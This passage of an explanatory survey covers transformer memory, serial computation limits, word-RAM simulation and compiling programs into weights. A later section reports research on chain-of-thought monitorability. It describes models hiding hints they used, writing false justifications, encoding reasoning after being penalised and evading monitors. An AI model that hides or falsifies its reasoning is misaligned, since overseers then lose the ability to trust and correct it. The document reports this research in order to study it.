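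The lexical mechanism is easiest to see in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which describes models with nearly all their weights forced to zero. When one of these models processes the Python line `current = set()`, a head in layer 4 copies the name `current` to the position of `set()`. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as both query and key to retrieve the fact that the variable is a set.

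All these lookups become less accurate as the list grows. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs a model could take in before its recall fell halfway to chance. For 29 open models with up to 12 billion weights, the number ranged from 3 to 24, the most the test allowed. The Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6, although the largest had 29 times as many weights as the smallest, while Qwen2.5 rose from 3 pairs at 0.5 billion weights to at least 24 at 3 billion. Today's leading models are far larger and can surely hold more. The decline still distinguishes these lookups from an ordinary computer memory, which returns every item equally well until it is full.

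### When networks learn to bind

Whether a network develops a memory of this kind depends on what it has to learn. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (Soni, Traylor and colleagues, 2026) uses a task from research on human working memory. The model reads a series of symbols, each with an instruction to store or ignore it and the name of one of two registers. For each symbol, the model must indicate whether it matches the one last stored in that register. The networks had only two layers with two heads each, and no feed-forward blocks.

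The networks learned to use keys to control storage and queries to control reading. A symbol marked "ignore" received a key that attracted only 0.4% of the attention, compared with 86.8% for stored symbols. The query selected the register, so changing the register in a query moved the attention to the other stored symbol. When each register had its own set of symbols, the networks could identify the register from the symbol alone, and they solved the task without learning to use registers. When symbols then appeared in new registers, these networks got 77% or 89% correct, depending on the version of the task, compared with 99.7% for networks that had learned to use registers.

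Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, reached a similar conclusion about variety in the training data. Their networks saw three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB and had to continue the pattern with new tokens. Li and Webb added a vector that stood for the other pattern and counted how often the answer changed to fit that pattern. The answer never changed this way in networks trained with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, but nearly always did with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, the rate was 5% after training on two patterns and 95% after training on ten.

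A network without attention also passed the same test, on the patterns and on a task of the form "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". So binding can't simply be a by-product of keys and queries. But this network read five tokens at fixed positions, so it didn't have to search a text of unknown length. Li and Webb don't know how it does the binding.

### When a value changes

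A transformer keeps the entries for old values alongside the new ones instead of overwriting them, which is its clearest difference from a computer's memory.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied texts in which box R contains a rabbit and box S a sock, and someone then swaps their contents. A computer would exchange the two entries, but the Gemma and Llama models in the study left the original pairs as they were. When asked what box R contained, they used the swap to redirect the lookup from R's label to S's, then retrieved "sock" from the sentence that first mentioned it. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to give the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of heads.

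Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested this with longer stories about seven boxes. From the activations at the last token, they could tell whether an object was in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy, but they could tell which box each object was in with less than 30% accuracy. The model seems to gather the relevant information after the question appears rather than keep an updated record of every box's contents. When a sentence says that a jar was removed from a box, the model attaches a tag to the jar that makes it less likely to mention the jar, whichever box the question concerns. From this, Tang and colleagues predicted mistakes that earlier tests had missed, and then found them.

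Models may still keep some running record. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that transferring part of a model's internal state from one story about moving objects to another shifted 28 to 59% of the answers about changed objects towards the first story, compared with 13 to 39% for a sham edit. The effect is modest, and the two ranges overlap.

A transformer can return an outdated value when earlier values remain in the text. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly changed the value of a variable and asked for the latest one. Of 333 wrong answers by Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were earlier values of the same variable. A simple classifier could usually still read the current value from the final layer, so the model hadn't lost it, but attention had favoured the old values. If the current value has a score of 2 and each old value has a score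 of 0, softmax gives the current value about 7.4 times as much attention as any one old value, but eight old values together get more attention than the current one.

Stronger models can handle more updates before they fail. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an outdated answer to 32 of 36 questions, while GPT-5 made no mistakes. But on logs of 2,048 warehouse and software operations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right current state only 9 times out of 40, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 18 times. Both were right all 40 times when they received the final state directly. Guo and colleagues corrected most of the old-value errors in smaller models by redirecting attention towards the current value, without changing any weights.

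One could also build overwriting into the network. In Brösamle (2026), *Latest Exact Match Attention*, every key and query is a string of plus and minus ones, and a head returns the value stored under the latest key that exactly matches the query. The software can then use an ordinary dictionary, where a new value replaces the old one under the same key. These language models, with up to 834 million weights, predicted text about as well as standard transformers roughly half their size. Exact matching gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so training has to begin with blended attention, which is easy to train but unreliable as memory, and gradually make the matching exact. Brösamle regards the method as a first attempt.

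### Facts in the feed-forward layers

Attention can take a model from Alice to France, but Paris has to come from the weights. Most research on this has concentrated on the feed-forward blocks, which contain the majority of the weights in a standard transformer. We can write such a block as a sum over its hidden units:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \max(0,\; x\cdot k_i + c_i)\, v_i + b_2$$

Here $k_i$ holds the weights leading into unit $i$, $c_i$ is that unit's entry in $b_1$, and $v_i$ holds the weights leading out of it. The block compares its input with every $k_i$ and adds up the vectors $v_i$, each scaled by its match score. So it has the form of a key-value memory, except that training fixes the entries and the match scores don't have to add up to one.

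Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined 160 of these keys in a 16-layer language model. Human readers found at least one pattern in the texts that most activated each key. The patterns were often superficial in the lower layers, such as text ending in a certain word, and more often topics in the upper layers. A typical input activated many entries at once, between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single entry. Ye and colleagues (2025) later found these entries nearly as easy to interpret as the features of a sparse autoencoder. The key-value description has therefore held up as an account of many entries making small contributions, rather than of each entry storing one fact.

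In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL stores individual facts. They gave the model a sentence about the Space Needle and added noise to the vectors for its name until the model no longer predicted "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations in one place at a time. Restoring the activations of middle-layer feed-forward blocks at the last token of the name did most to bring "Seattle" back.

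They then edited facts by treating the second matrix of such a block, $W$, as a correlation matrix memory. If $k$ is the key for the Eiffel Tower and $v$ is a value that makes the model answer "Rome", the new matrix is

$$W' = W + (v - Wk)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k)^{T}}{k^{T}C^{-1}k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The matrix $C$ records how keys overlap in ordinary text, and its inverse keeps the change small along directions that other facts use heavily. After the edit, GPT-2 XL also answered that the tower was in Rome when the question was worded differently.

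*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best where the restoring experiment had located a fact, as they should if the fact had a definite place. In GPT-J, a fact's location barely predicted where an edit would succeed. Some layers were easier to edit than others, whatever the fact. The success of Meng and colleagues' edits therefore does not show that they had found the record and rewritten it. A programmer can likewise change what a program prints by altering any of several instructions, without touching the cell that holds the data.

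The location of an edit may matter more for how long the change lasts. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited the parts of a model that look up a fact rather than those that pass on the answer, and the old fact was then harder to restore by further training. *AlphaEdit* (2025) restricts each change to directions that leave the outputs for a large sample of other facts unchanged, which allows many more edits before the model deteriorates. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for locating and editing facts, still relies on the picture of a residual stream that every block reads from and writes to.

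Reported success rates for model editing can be misleading. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that many tests had fed the model part of the correct answer while it was answering. When the models had to answer unaided, success fell from about 96% to 38.5%.

### One-way facts and two-step questions

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. A person who had learned this could usually say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. But if the name came first in training, the models could go from the name to the description but not back. GPT-4 named a celebrity's mother 79% of the time, but identified the celebrity from the mother's name only 33% of the time. The same models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt.

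This one-way retrieval is evidence against storage like a database that can be searched by any column, but not against a key-value memory. A Python dictionary also leads from key to value and not back, as does the matrix edited by Meng and colleagues. However, a computer can go through all the entries in a dictionary until it finds the right value, and a feed-forward block can't.

Later work suggests that the reversal curse comes from how models train. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie et al., 2025) describes a language model trained to fill in missing words in any order, which beat GPT-4o at giving the line that comes before a given line of a poem. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trace the problem to models representing the same thing differently when they read about it and when they predict it. For ordinary left-to-right models, the practical remedy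 is still to include facts in both directions in the training data.

Two-step questions show a different limit. To complete "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. A computer can read any memory cell at any time, but a transformer can use the weights of layer 10 only while the computation is passing through layer 10. If it identifies Lennon in layer 20, it is too late to use a fact about his wife stored in layer 10.

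Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Hopping Too Late*. They took questions a model had answered wrongly, copied the activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, and let the model continue. In up to 66% of cases, at least one such copy produced the right answer. Trying many pairs of layers for each question raised that figure, but the result is hard to explain unless the model had the fact and reached it too late. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found in small networks that a fact had to be present in the upper layers to serve as the second step. Making the layers share their weights helped, since every fact is then available at every depth.

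Recent models do much better on two-step questions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas in the intermediate steps before the answer, "Austin", and when they replaced these with features for California, the model said "Sacramento". Greenblatt (2026) asked a range of models two-step questions about well-known facts without letting them write out their reasoning. GPT-4 answered about 10% of them and Gemini 3 Pro about 60%. Larger models might keep copies of a fact at several depths, or find the intermediate answer earlier, but nobody has established which. Under either explanation, whether a model can use a fact still depends on the layer at which the fact is needed.

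### Superposition

A network can store more facts than it has separate places for, because the facts can overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a very small network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when several were usually present at once, but when features were rare, it kept all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

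A little arithmetic explains why rarity matters. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of 0.31, while the others have an overlap of −0.81. Let the network scale everything up by 1.45, subtract 0.45 and set negative results to zero:

| Features present | What the network recovers for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
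| 1 and 3 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

Elhage and colleagues used the term superposition for storing more features than a network has dimensions. One such network recovers a single feature perfectly, but it recovers two neighbouring features too strongly when they occur together. When features 1 and 3 occur together, it loses both and recovers feature 2, which wasn't there. This kind of storage works only as long as such combinations are uncommon.

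Superposition explains why each input activates so many entries, why one unit often responds to several unrelated things, and why changing one fact in the weights disturbs others. It is also one reason for forcing most of a network's weights to zero, as in the model that tracked `current`, since that tends to separate overlapping features, though the model loses some ability. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that open language models represent far more tokens than they have dimensions, and that their errors shrink as the models get wider, roughly as expected if overlap caused them.

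### Models with a real lookup table

Some recent transformer designs include a table of weights with definite addresses. Brösamle distinguishes these tables from the memory in attention because they hold what the model learned in training rather than what it is currently reading.

Memory layers, which date from work by Lample and colleagues in 2019, use learned keys. Each key combines two halves, and each half has a thousand possibilities, so the layer can search a million entries by scoring only 2,000 half-keys. It then blends the values of the few best matches. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 128 billion weights in these layers. These models beat ordinary models that used more than twice as much computation, with the largest gain on questions of fact.

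*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes Engram, a module that comes closer to a computer's memory. Engram calculates a row number in a table from the last two or three tokens, using a hash function, a fixed formula that scatters its results over the table. The address therefore doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. Different phrases can land on the same row, so Engram uses several hash functions, and a gate suppresses results that don't suit the context. When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off in a trained model, its scores on factual questions fell to between 29% and 44% of their original level, while its reading comprehension scores stayed at 81% or more of theirs. An ordinary transformer has no comparable part to switch off, because the same weights hold facts and do much of the other work.

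Storing facts in definite places also makes it easier to add new ones without losing old ones. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught facts to a model with memory layers by updating only the memory entries that those facts used far more than other text did. The model's score on an older set of questions fell by 11%. When they taught a model the same facts by adjusting all its weights, the score fell by 89%.

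## Serial steps in a parallel system

A stored-program computer has a memory and carries out instructions in order, using a counter to determine which one comes next. Researchers doubted that brains work this way long before anyone built a transformer.

### The hundred-step rule

John von Neumann, who helped design the 1946 computer, took up the question in lectures that he was due to give at Yale in 1956 but never finished writing. Language Log's *Brain Wars* quotes his conclusion that the nervous system works with less "logical and arithmetical depth" than ordinary mathematics, meaning that fewer steps have to follow one another. The retina, for example, reorganizes an image through only three synapses in a row. Von Neumann also thought the brain's signals were too imprecise for long calculations, in which each step passes its errors on to the next.

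*Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) estimates how many serial steps the brain has time for in a simple task. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, so if each step takes five milliseconds, there is time for about 100 steps in a row. The best artificial intelligence programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks, and were less general.

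This rule limits how many steps can follow one another, not how much computing the brain can do. With about 100 billion neurons, 100 steps leave room for 10 trillion neuron responses. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) quotes the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who wrote that a brain built as a serial digital computer would be a "computational tortoise", and that the real brain avoids this by being massively parallel.

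The rule applies only to quick tasks, though. Someone who spends a minute on long division has time for about 12,000 neural steps in a row. The linguist Mark Liberman correctly adds on Language Log that learning in artificial networks takes millions or billions of steps, but the hundred-step rule is about using an ability on one picture after the network has learned it.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate the parallel alternative with the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. In their 26-unit network, units that fit the same view strengthen each other and suppress units that fit the opposite view, so the judgements about corners, edges and distances flip together. The network has no list of instructions that puts one judgement before another.

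Electronic switches are about a million times faster than neurons, so speed doesn't prevent an artificial network from running a long serial program, but a transformer is limited by its number of layers. Every forward pass in MiniMax-M2 goes through 124 blocks in a row, two in each layer, which happens to be close to the number of steps that Feldman and colleagues allowed for half a second of thought.

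### Eight pointers in three rounds

A machine that can take only a few steps in sequence may have to solve a problem with a different algorithm from the one a serial machine would use. Suppose a program begins with `b = 8`, `c = b` and `d = c`, continues in the same way up to `i = h`, and then prints the value of i. Each variable points to the item on the right of its equals sign. A serial algorithm follows eight pointers, from i to h, g, f, e, d, c, b and finally 8.

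A parallel machine can use pointer doubling. In each round, every variable simultaneously replaces its pointer with the pointer of the variable it points to. The number 8 points to itself.

| Variable | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | h | g | e | 8 |
| g | f | e | c | 8 |
| e | d | c | 8 | 8 |
| c | b | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Every round doubles the distance each pointer covers, so three rounds are enough for eight pointers and ten are enough for 1,000. The method does more total work, because eight variables update their pointers three times each, but it takes less time.

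The doubling machine doesn't go from i to h, then to g, then to f, because i never points to f, though someone who saw only its correct answers might say that it does. Changing d to point to the number 5 after each machine has taken its first step can reveal the difference. The serial program will answer 5 because it has not yet reached d. The doubling machine will still answer 8 because, after its first step, it gets from i to 8 through g, e and c.

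A transformer could carry out these rounds, since an attention head can follow a pointer and the model processes all positions at once. The variable-tracking model that Wu and colleagues trained mostly passes a value from line to line over several layers, at least in short chains. Doubling would explain how its 12 layers handle chains of 13 steps, but their experiments don't establish that the model uses it.

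### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Even with doubling, a longer chain needs more rounds, but a trained transformer has a fixed number of layers. Theorists have therefore tried to work out which problems a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of every length.

They do this by comparing the network with a circuit, which sends its input through gates that each perform one simple operation. The depth of the circuit is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which is 1 when more than half of the inputs are 1. Each gate can have any number of inputs.

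William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and Noah Smith proved in 2022 that a single forward pass stays within $\mathsf{TC}^0$ if each attention head averages equally over its best-matching positions. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved the same for softmax attention if the network's numbers have only about $\log n$ digits for a text of $n$ tokens. The results hold mainly because majority gates can add any quantity of numbers in a fixed number of steps. An attention head mostly does addition, so a circuit of fixed depth can compute each layer, and therefore any fixed number of layers.

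Some problems that look serial are nevertheless in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. To find out whether a row of binary digits contains an odd number of ones, a serial program can read one digit at a time and flip a switch at every 1. A circuit can do it in two stages. First, for every number $k$, it checks whether at least $k$ of the digits are ones, and $T_k$ is 1 if so. With four digits, it then computes

$$T_1 - T_2 + T_3 - T_4$$

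which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For three ones, the sum is $1 - 1 + 1 - 0 = 1$. A longer row needs more gates but no more stages. Multiplication and sorting are in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ too.

Other problems probably need more depth as the input grows, such as following a chain of pointers of any length or tracking five objects while someone repeatedly rearranges them. The same tracking problem with four objects is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning a series of actions whose results are partly random. Even circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input size probably can't do this in general. All of these limits rest on widely believed conjectures.

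The $\mathsf{TC}^0$ result also concerns texts of unlimited length, but every real model has a maximum input length. A model with a few dozen layers can do enough doubling rounds to follow any chain of pointers that fits into its input. If such a model writes out the chain one step at a time, we can't conclude from the $\mathsf{TC}^0$ result that it had to.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a measure that gives actual numbers. They count elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, along the longest path between two points where the model produces readable text. They call the result opaque serial depth. For the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion weights, they calculate that the depth is at most

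$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps, because a machine can add $T$ numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in $\log_2 T$ rounds. These figures are upper limits, since some cleverer circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have to limit the size of the circuit. Otherwise a giant table with the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow way to compute anything.

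Some current models run the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, and each repetition adds serial steps without adding weights. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI built part of GPT-6 Astra this way, as a looped transformer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

Some language models revise a whole stretch of text over many rounds instead of writing from left to right. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) measures the opaque serial depth of one such model, meaning the amount of hidden serial computation. This depth is up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can't read what the model passes from one round to the next, but only 1.1 times if they can. The result therefore depends on what we count as readable as well as on the design of the network.

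### How written text adds steps

A model that writes a chain of thought can use more than one pass through its layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that a transformer has to put any sufficiently long serial computation into its text, because written tokens are the only way for information to get from the last layer back to the first.

A model that writes "h, g, f" and so on needs only one lookup per pass to follow the chain from i. A chain of 1,000 pointers takes more tokens but no more layers. Writing also helps with two-step questions, which models can fail by finding the intermediate answer too late in the pass. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, the model can look up Lennon's wife in whichever layer holds the fact. However, each token carries little information to the next pass, at most 17.6 bits with MiniMax-M2's vocabulary.

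The text a transformer generates can supply parts of a computer that the transformer lacks. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* describes a hand-built model that records every change to a simulated memory as an address followed by the new value. To read cell 20, the model finds the latest entry with that address, so adding an entry has the same effect as overwriting the cell.

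This simulated memory also holds a program counter, in cell 0. The program itself is in the feed-forward weights. At each step, the model reads the counter, finds the matching line of the program, fetches the values that the line uses, computes the result and writes down what has changed. To jump, it writes a different number in cell 0.

For the line `q = b`, with b in cell 20 and q in cell 21, the model would look up the latest entry for cell 20, find 8, and then write "21" and "8" in binary. If b had just changed to 5, the model would write "21" and "5". The steps happen in order, each using the result of the one before, as in an ordinary computer.

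### Transformers and the word-RAM

Theorists have known since 2021 that a transformer with chain of thought can in principle run any algorithm. Their proofs used a Turing machine, an idealized computer that moves along a tape and reads one cell at a time. To reach the other end of the tape, it has to pass through every cell in between. The number of tokens the transformer generates in these proofs therefore grows with the square of the number of steps in an ordinary program.

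A word-RAM is a closer model of a real computer. It has a program, a few registers and $2^w$ memory cells, each holding a word of $w$ bits. It can read or write any cell in one step. If a transformer could simulate a word-RAM with little overhead, it could run textbook algorithms in close to their standard number of steps.

Brösamle proved this in 2026 for transformers with the modified attention that looks up exact matches, and also proved that a word-RAM can cheaply simulate these transformers. For the query $q_i$, a head returns

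$$o_i = v_\ell, \qquad \ell = \max\{\,j < i : k_j = q_i\,\}$$

which is the value under the latest exactly matching key, or 0 if there is none.

For any word-RAM, the first theorem constructs a transformer of this kind that produces the same output. The transformer writes tokens that record how each step changes the registers, the memory and the program counter. If the program runs for $t$ steps, the number of tokens grows in proportion to $tw$, plus a similar term for writing the output. The number of layers grows with $w$ but not with $t$, so the same network can simulate the program however long it runs. The number of different keys grows with the memory the program uses.

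Conversely, the second theorem shows that for any transformer of this kind with $N$ weights, a word-RAM program can produce the same text in a number of steps per token proportional to $N$, however long the text is. The program stores each head's keys in a branching tree, where it can find a 64-digit key by following 64 branches. Software for standard attention has to compare each query with all the earlier keys, so each token takes more steps as the text gets longer.

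Together, the theorems imply that a word-RAM program can be converted into a transformer and back. The resulting program is slower than the original by a factor that depends on the program's length and the word size, and it needs more memory by a factor that depends only on the word size. Brösamle points out that a Turing machine would lose this efficiency because it can't jump straight to an entry.

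The correspondence is much closer than the general ability of universal machines to imitate one another, but it doesn't supply a readable program for a trained network. The program in the second theorem has roughly as many instructions as the network has weights, and it only carries out the network's arithmetic. It would match the network perfectly without showing whether the network sorts, searches or follows variables. The first theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

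Brösamle also trained transformers with this attention to recall pairs and predict text, rather than to run programs. A two-layer network learned to recall pairs of tokens from texts with only eight pairs, then did so almost perfectly with 4,096. When the same first token appeared with several partners, the network gave the latest partner, while a standard transformer spread its predictions over all of them.

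On ordinary text, these models did worse than standard transformers. In the largest, with 834 million weights, about 10% of the heads never found a match. Training a smaller model on five times as much text improved its predictions but made its recall worse. Brösamle thinks the training method is partly the cause, so a better one might narrow the gap.

*Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) gives three constructions that cover different kinds of attention. In the first, a head picks the best-matching key, even if the match isn't exact, and breaks ties by taking the latest one. The other two average over all the best matches. One of these passes whole vectors from step to step instead of tokens, and the other adds a recurrent layer.

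| Attention | Other conditions | Chain-of-thought steps per program step |
|---|---|---|
| Latest exact match | More layers for larger words | About $w$ |
| Best match, latest if tied | Longer vectors for larger words | About $w^2$, or $w$ without multiplication and division |
| Average of best matches | Vectors in place of written tokens | About $w^2$, or $w$ without multiplication and division |
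| Average of best matches | Recurrent layer | About $w^2$, or $w$ without multiplication and division |

At $w^2$ tokens per step, a million-step program with 32-bit words would need about a billion tokens, ignoring constant factors. The older method, which goes through a Turing machine, would need about a trillion. No method that writes tokens from a fixed alphabet can use far fewer than $w$ tokens per step, because writing down a word takes about $w$ tokens.

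Brösamle doubts that a word-RAM could simulate best-match attention as efficiently, because nobody knows an equally fast way to find the nearest key when none has to match exactly. Standard softmax attention is even less like a computer's memory. In a 2026 paper, Brösamle and Stephan Eckstein showed that softmax transformers with low-precision numbers can simulate a Turing machine using little memory if they summarize their chain of thought as they go. That result doesn't establish the two-way correspondence with a word-RAM.

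### Whether models take the steps they write

In these constructions, the written steps are the computation, because the next pass depends on them. A trained model may write similar text but get its answer another way. Suppose it writes "i, h, g, f, e, d, c, b, 8" in reply to the question about i. It might have followed each pointer as it wrote, or it might have found the 8 by pointer doubling before it wrote anything and then filled in the rest.

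We can test this by changing the text. If we replace the "e" with a variable that leads to 5 and let the model continue, it should end with 5 if it relies on its written steps, and still end with 8 if it already has the answer. This is an interchange intervention on text instead of activations. An answer of 5 would show only that the model uses what it writes, not how each forward pass finds the next letter.

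Models are getting better at working without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason when they can't write their reasoning down, and how well they can control what their written reasoning shows. Unwritten reasoning improved with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity, meaning the underlying model predicted text better. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' text could increase the models' control over what they write.

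draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are closely linked. OpenAI itself described the set of tasks that GPT-6 Astra can do without any chain of thought as "greatly expanded", according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

A model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps may still rely on those steps when it does write them, so this ability is only indirect evidence about any particular piece of written reasoning. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies for how much a reader can learn from a chain of thought. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the study, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at evading a monitor in some tests.

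*IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, gives more direct evidence that the text leaves things out. It describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for their choices.

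A model's written steps may contribute to its answer even if they don't mention a hint it used. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied in 2026 that a hint can shape the steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. The false justifications are harder to explain this way.

The written steps can also be wrong when the answer is right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found this often in grade-school mathematics, and more often on harder problems, although the experiment gave the models no reason to hide anything. In an ordinary program, an invalid step would usually make the output wrong. These models must have corrected the error silently or reached the answer in some way they didn't write down.

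A model's written steps are most likely to be the steps it actually uses when the task is too long for a single pass. Scott Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models had trouble evading a monitor on tasks that required a chain of thought. But people may not always be able to read the steps. In another 2025 experiment, researchers penalized a model for using certain strings of text in its reasoning, and it learned to encode the same reasoning.

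## Compiling programs into weights, and training as compilation

Compilation requires a source program, a target language, and a guarantee that the translation does what the source does. When a compiler turned `b = 8`, `q = b`, `print q` into numbered instructions, the seven-instruction and two-instruction versions were both correct because both printed 8. An interpreter reads and executes the same three lines one at a time, without translating them first, so it needs the source every time the program runs. The machine can run compiled code without the source.

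For transformers, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *ALTA*, write the guarantee as an equation:

$$T(x, C(P)) \approx I(P, x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

Here $P$ is a program, $C(P)$ is the weights that the compiler makes from it, and $T$ is the transformer's output with those weights. $I(P, x)$ is the result of running $P$ on $x$ with an interpreter. The two sides may differ only by rounding errors.

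When people say they have put a program into a transformer, they may mean that its weights are the compiled program, or that its weights are an interpreter and the program is part of the input. To tell which, we need to identify which parts of the system hold the program and the data, and which part runs the program.

### From a RASP program to weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose programs work on a whole sequence at once. Its `select` operation tests every pair of positions and marks those that pass, such as pairs with the same token. `aggregate` then gives each position the average of the numbers at the positions it selected. If three positions hold 10, 20 and 30, and each selects itself and everything before it, the result is 10, 15 and 20. `selector_width` counts the positions each one selected. In a transformer,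 attention does the selecting and averaging, while feed-forward blocks do arithmetic at each position separately.

This RASP program counts matching tokens:

`same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)`
`count = selector_width(same)`

In a transformer that reads from left to right, it counts how many times each token has appeared so far, including the current occurrence. For the letters of "hello", the result is 1, 1, 1, 2, 1.

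One attention head and one feed-forward block are enough to run it. We put a start marker before the text and give the marker and every letter a separate coordinate in the residual stream. We then choose the query and key weights so that each letter has a score of 10 with copies of itself, 10 with the marker and 0 with everything else. The value is 1 for the marker and 0 for every letter. A letter that has appeared $n$ times splits nearly all its attention equally between the marker and those $n$ copies, so the head's output is

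$$a = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

At the second "l" in "hello", this is 1/3. The feed-forward block has to turn 1/2 into 1, 1/3 into 2, and so on. For counts up to 4, it can compute

$$\text{count} = 4 - 6a + 6\max(0, \tfrac{1}{3} - a) + 8\max(0, \tfrac{1}{4} - a)$$

Each higher count needs another hidden unit with a larger weight (10, then 12, and so on), so the weights grow with the length of the text. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) gives this growth as one possible reason to restrict what a program may do with such counts.

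Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, automated this kind of translation. Their compiler, Tracr, works in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program's operations, showing which ones need the results of others.
2. It works out which values each operation could produce.
3. It translates each operation into an attention head or a feed-forward block.
4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
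5. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, which no other variable may use.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

Tracr can also compile a program that sorts numbers. For each number, the program counts how many others are smaller to find its place in the sorted order, and a second attention layer moves it there. The compiled models leave out the rescaling step that ordinary transformers apply before each block.

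People also write weights by hand. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes a multiplication model with no feed-forward blocks. One of its heads gives each digit attention in proportion to its place value, and multiplying the resulting average by 11,111 gives the product. The weights do not contain the usual method of long multiplication.

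### Loops and jumps

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because an ordinary transformer runs each layer once. The ALTA language allows such loops by compiling a program into a single layer that runs repeatedly until every position has finished.

The main example determines whether a row of binary digits has an odd number of ones. Every position starts with its own digit, and only the first is marked as done. In each pass, a position that isn't done looks at its left neighbour. If the neighbour is done, the position combines the neighbour's result with its own digit and becomes done too. For the input 1, 0, 1, the run goes like this:

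| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, done | 0 | 1 |
| After pass 1 | 1, done | 1, done | 1 |
| After pass 2 | 1, done | 1, done | 0, done |

The last position holds 0 because the number of ones is even. This method needs one fewer pass than there are digits, whereas the circuit for the same problem has two stages.

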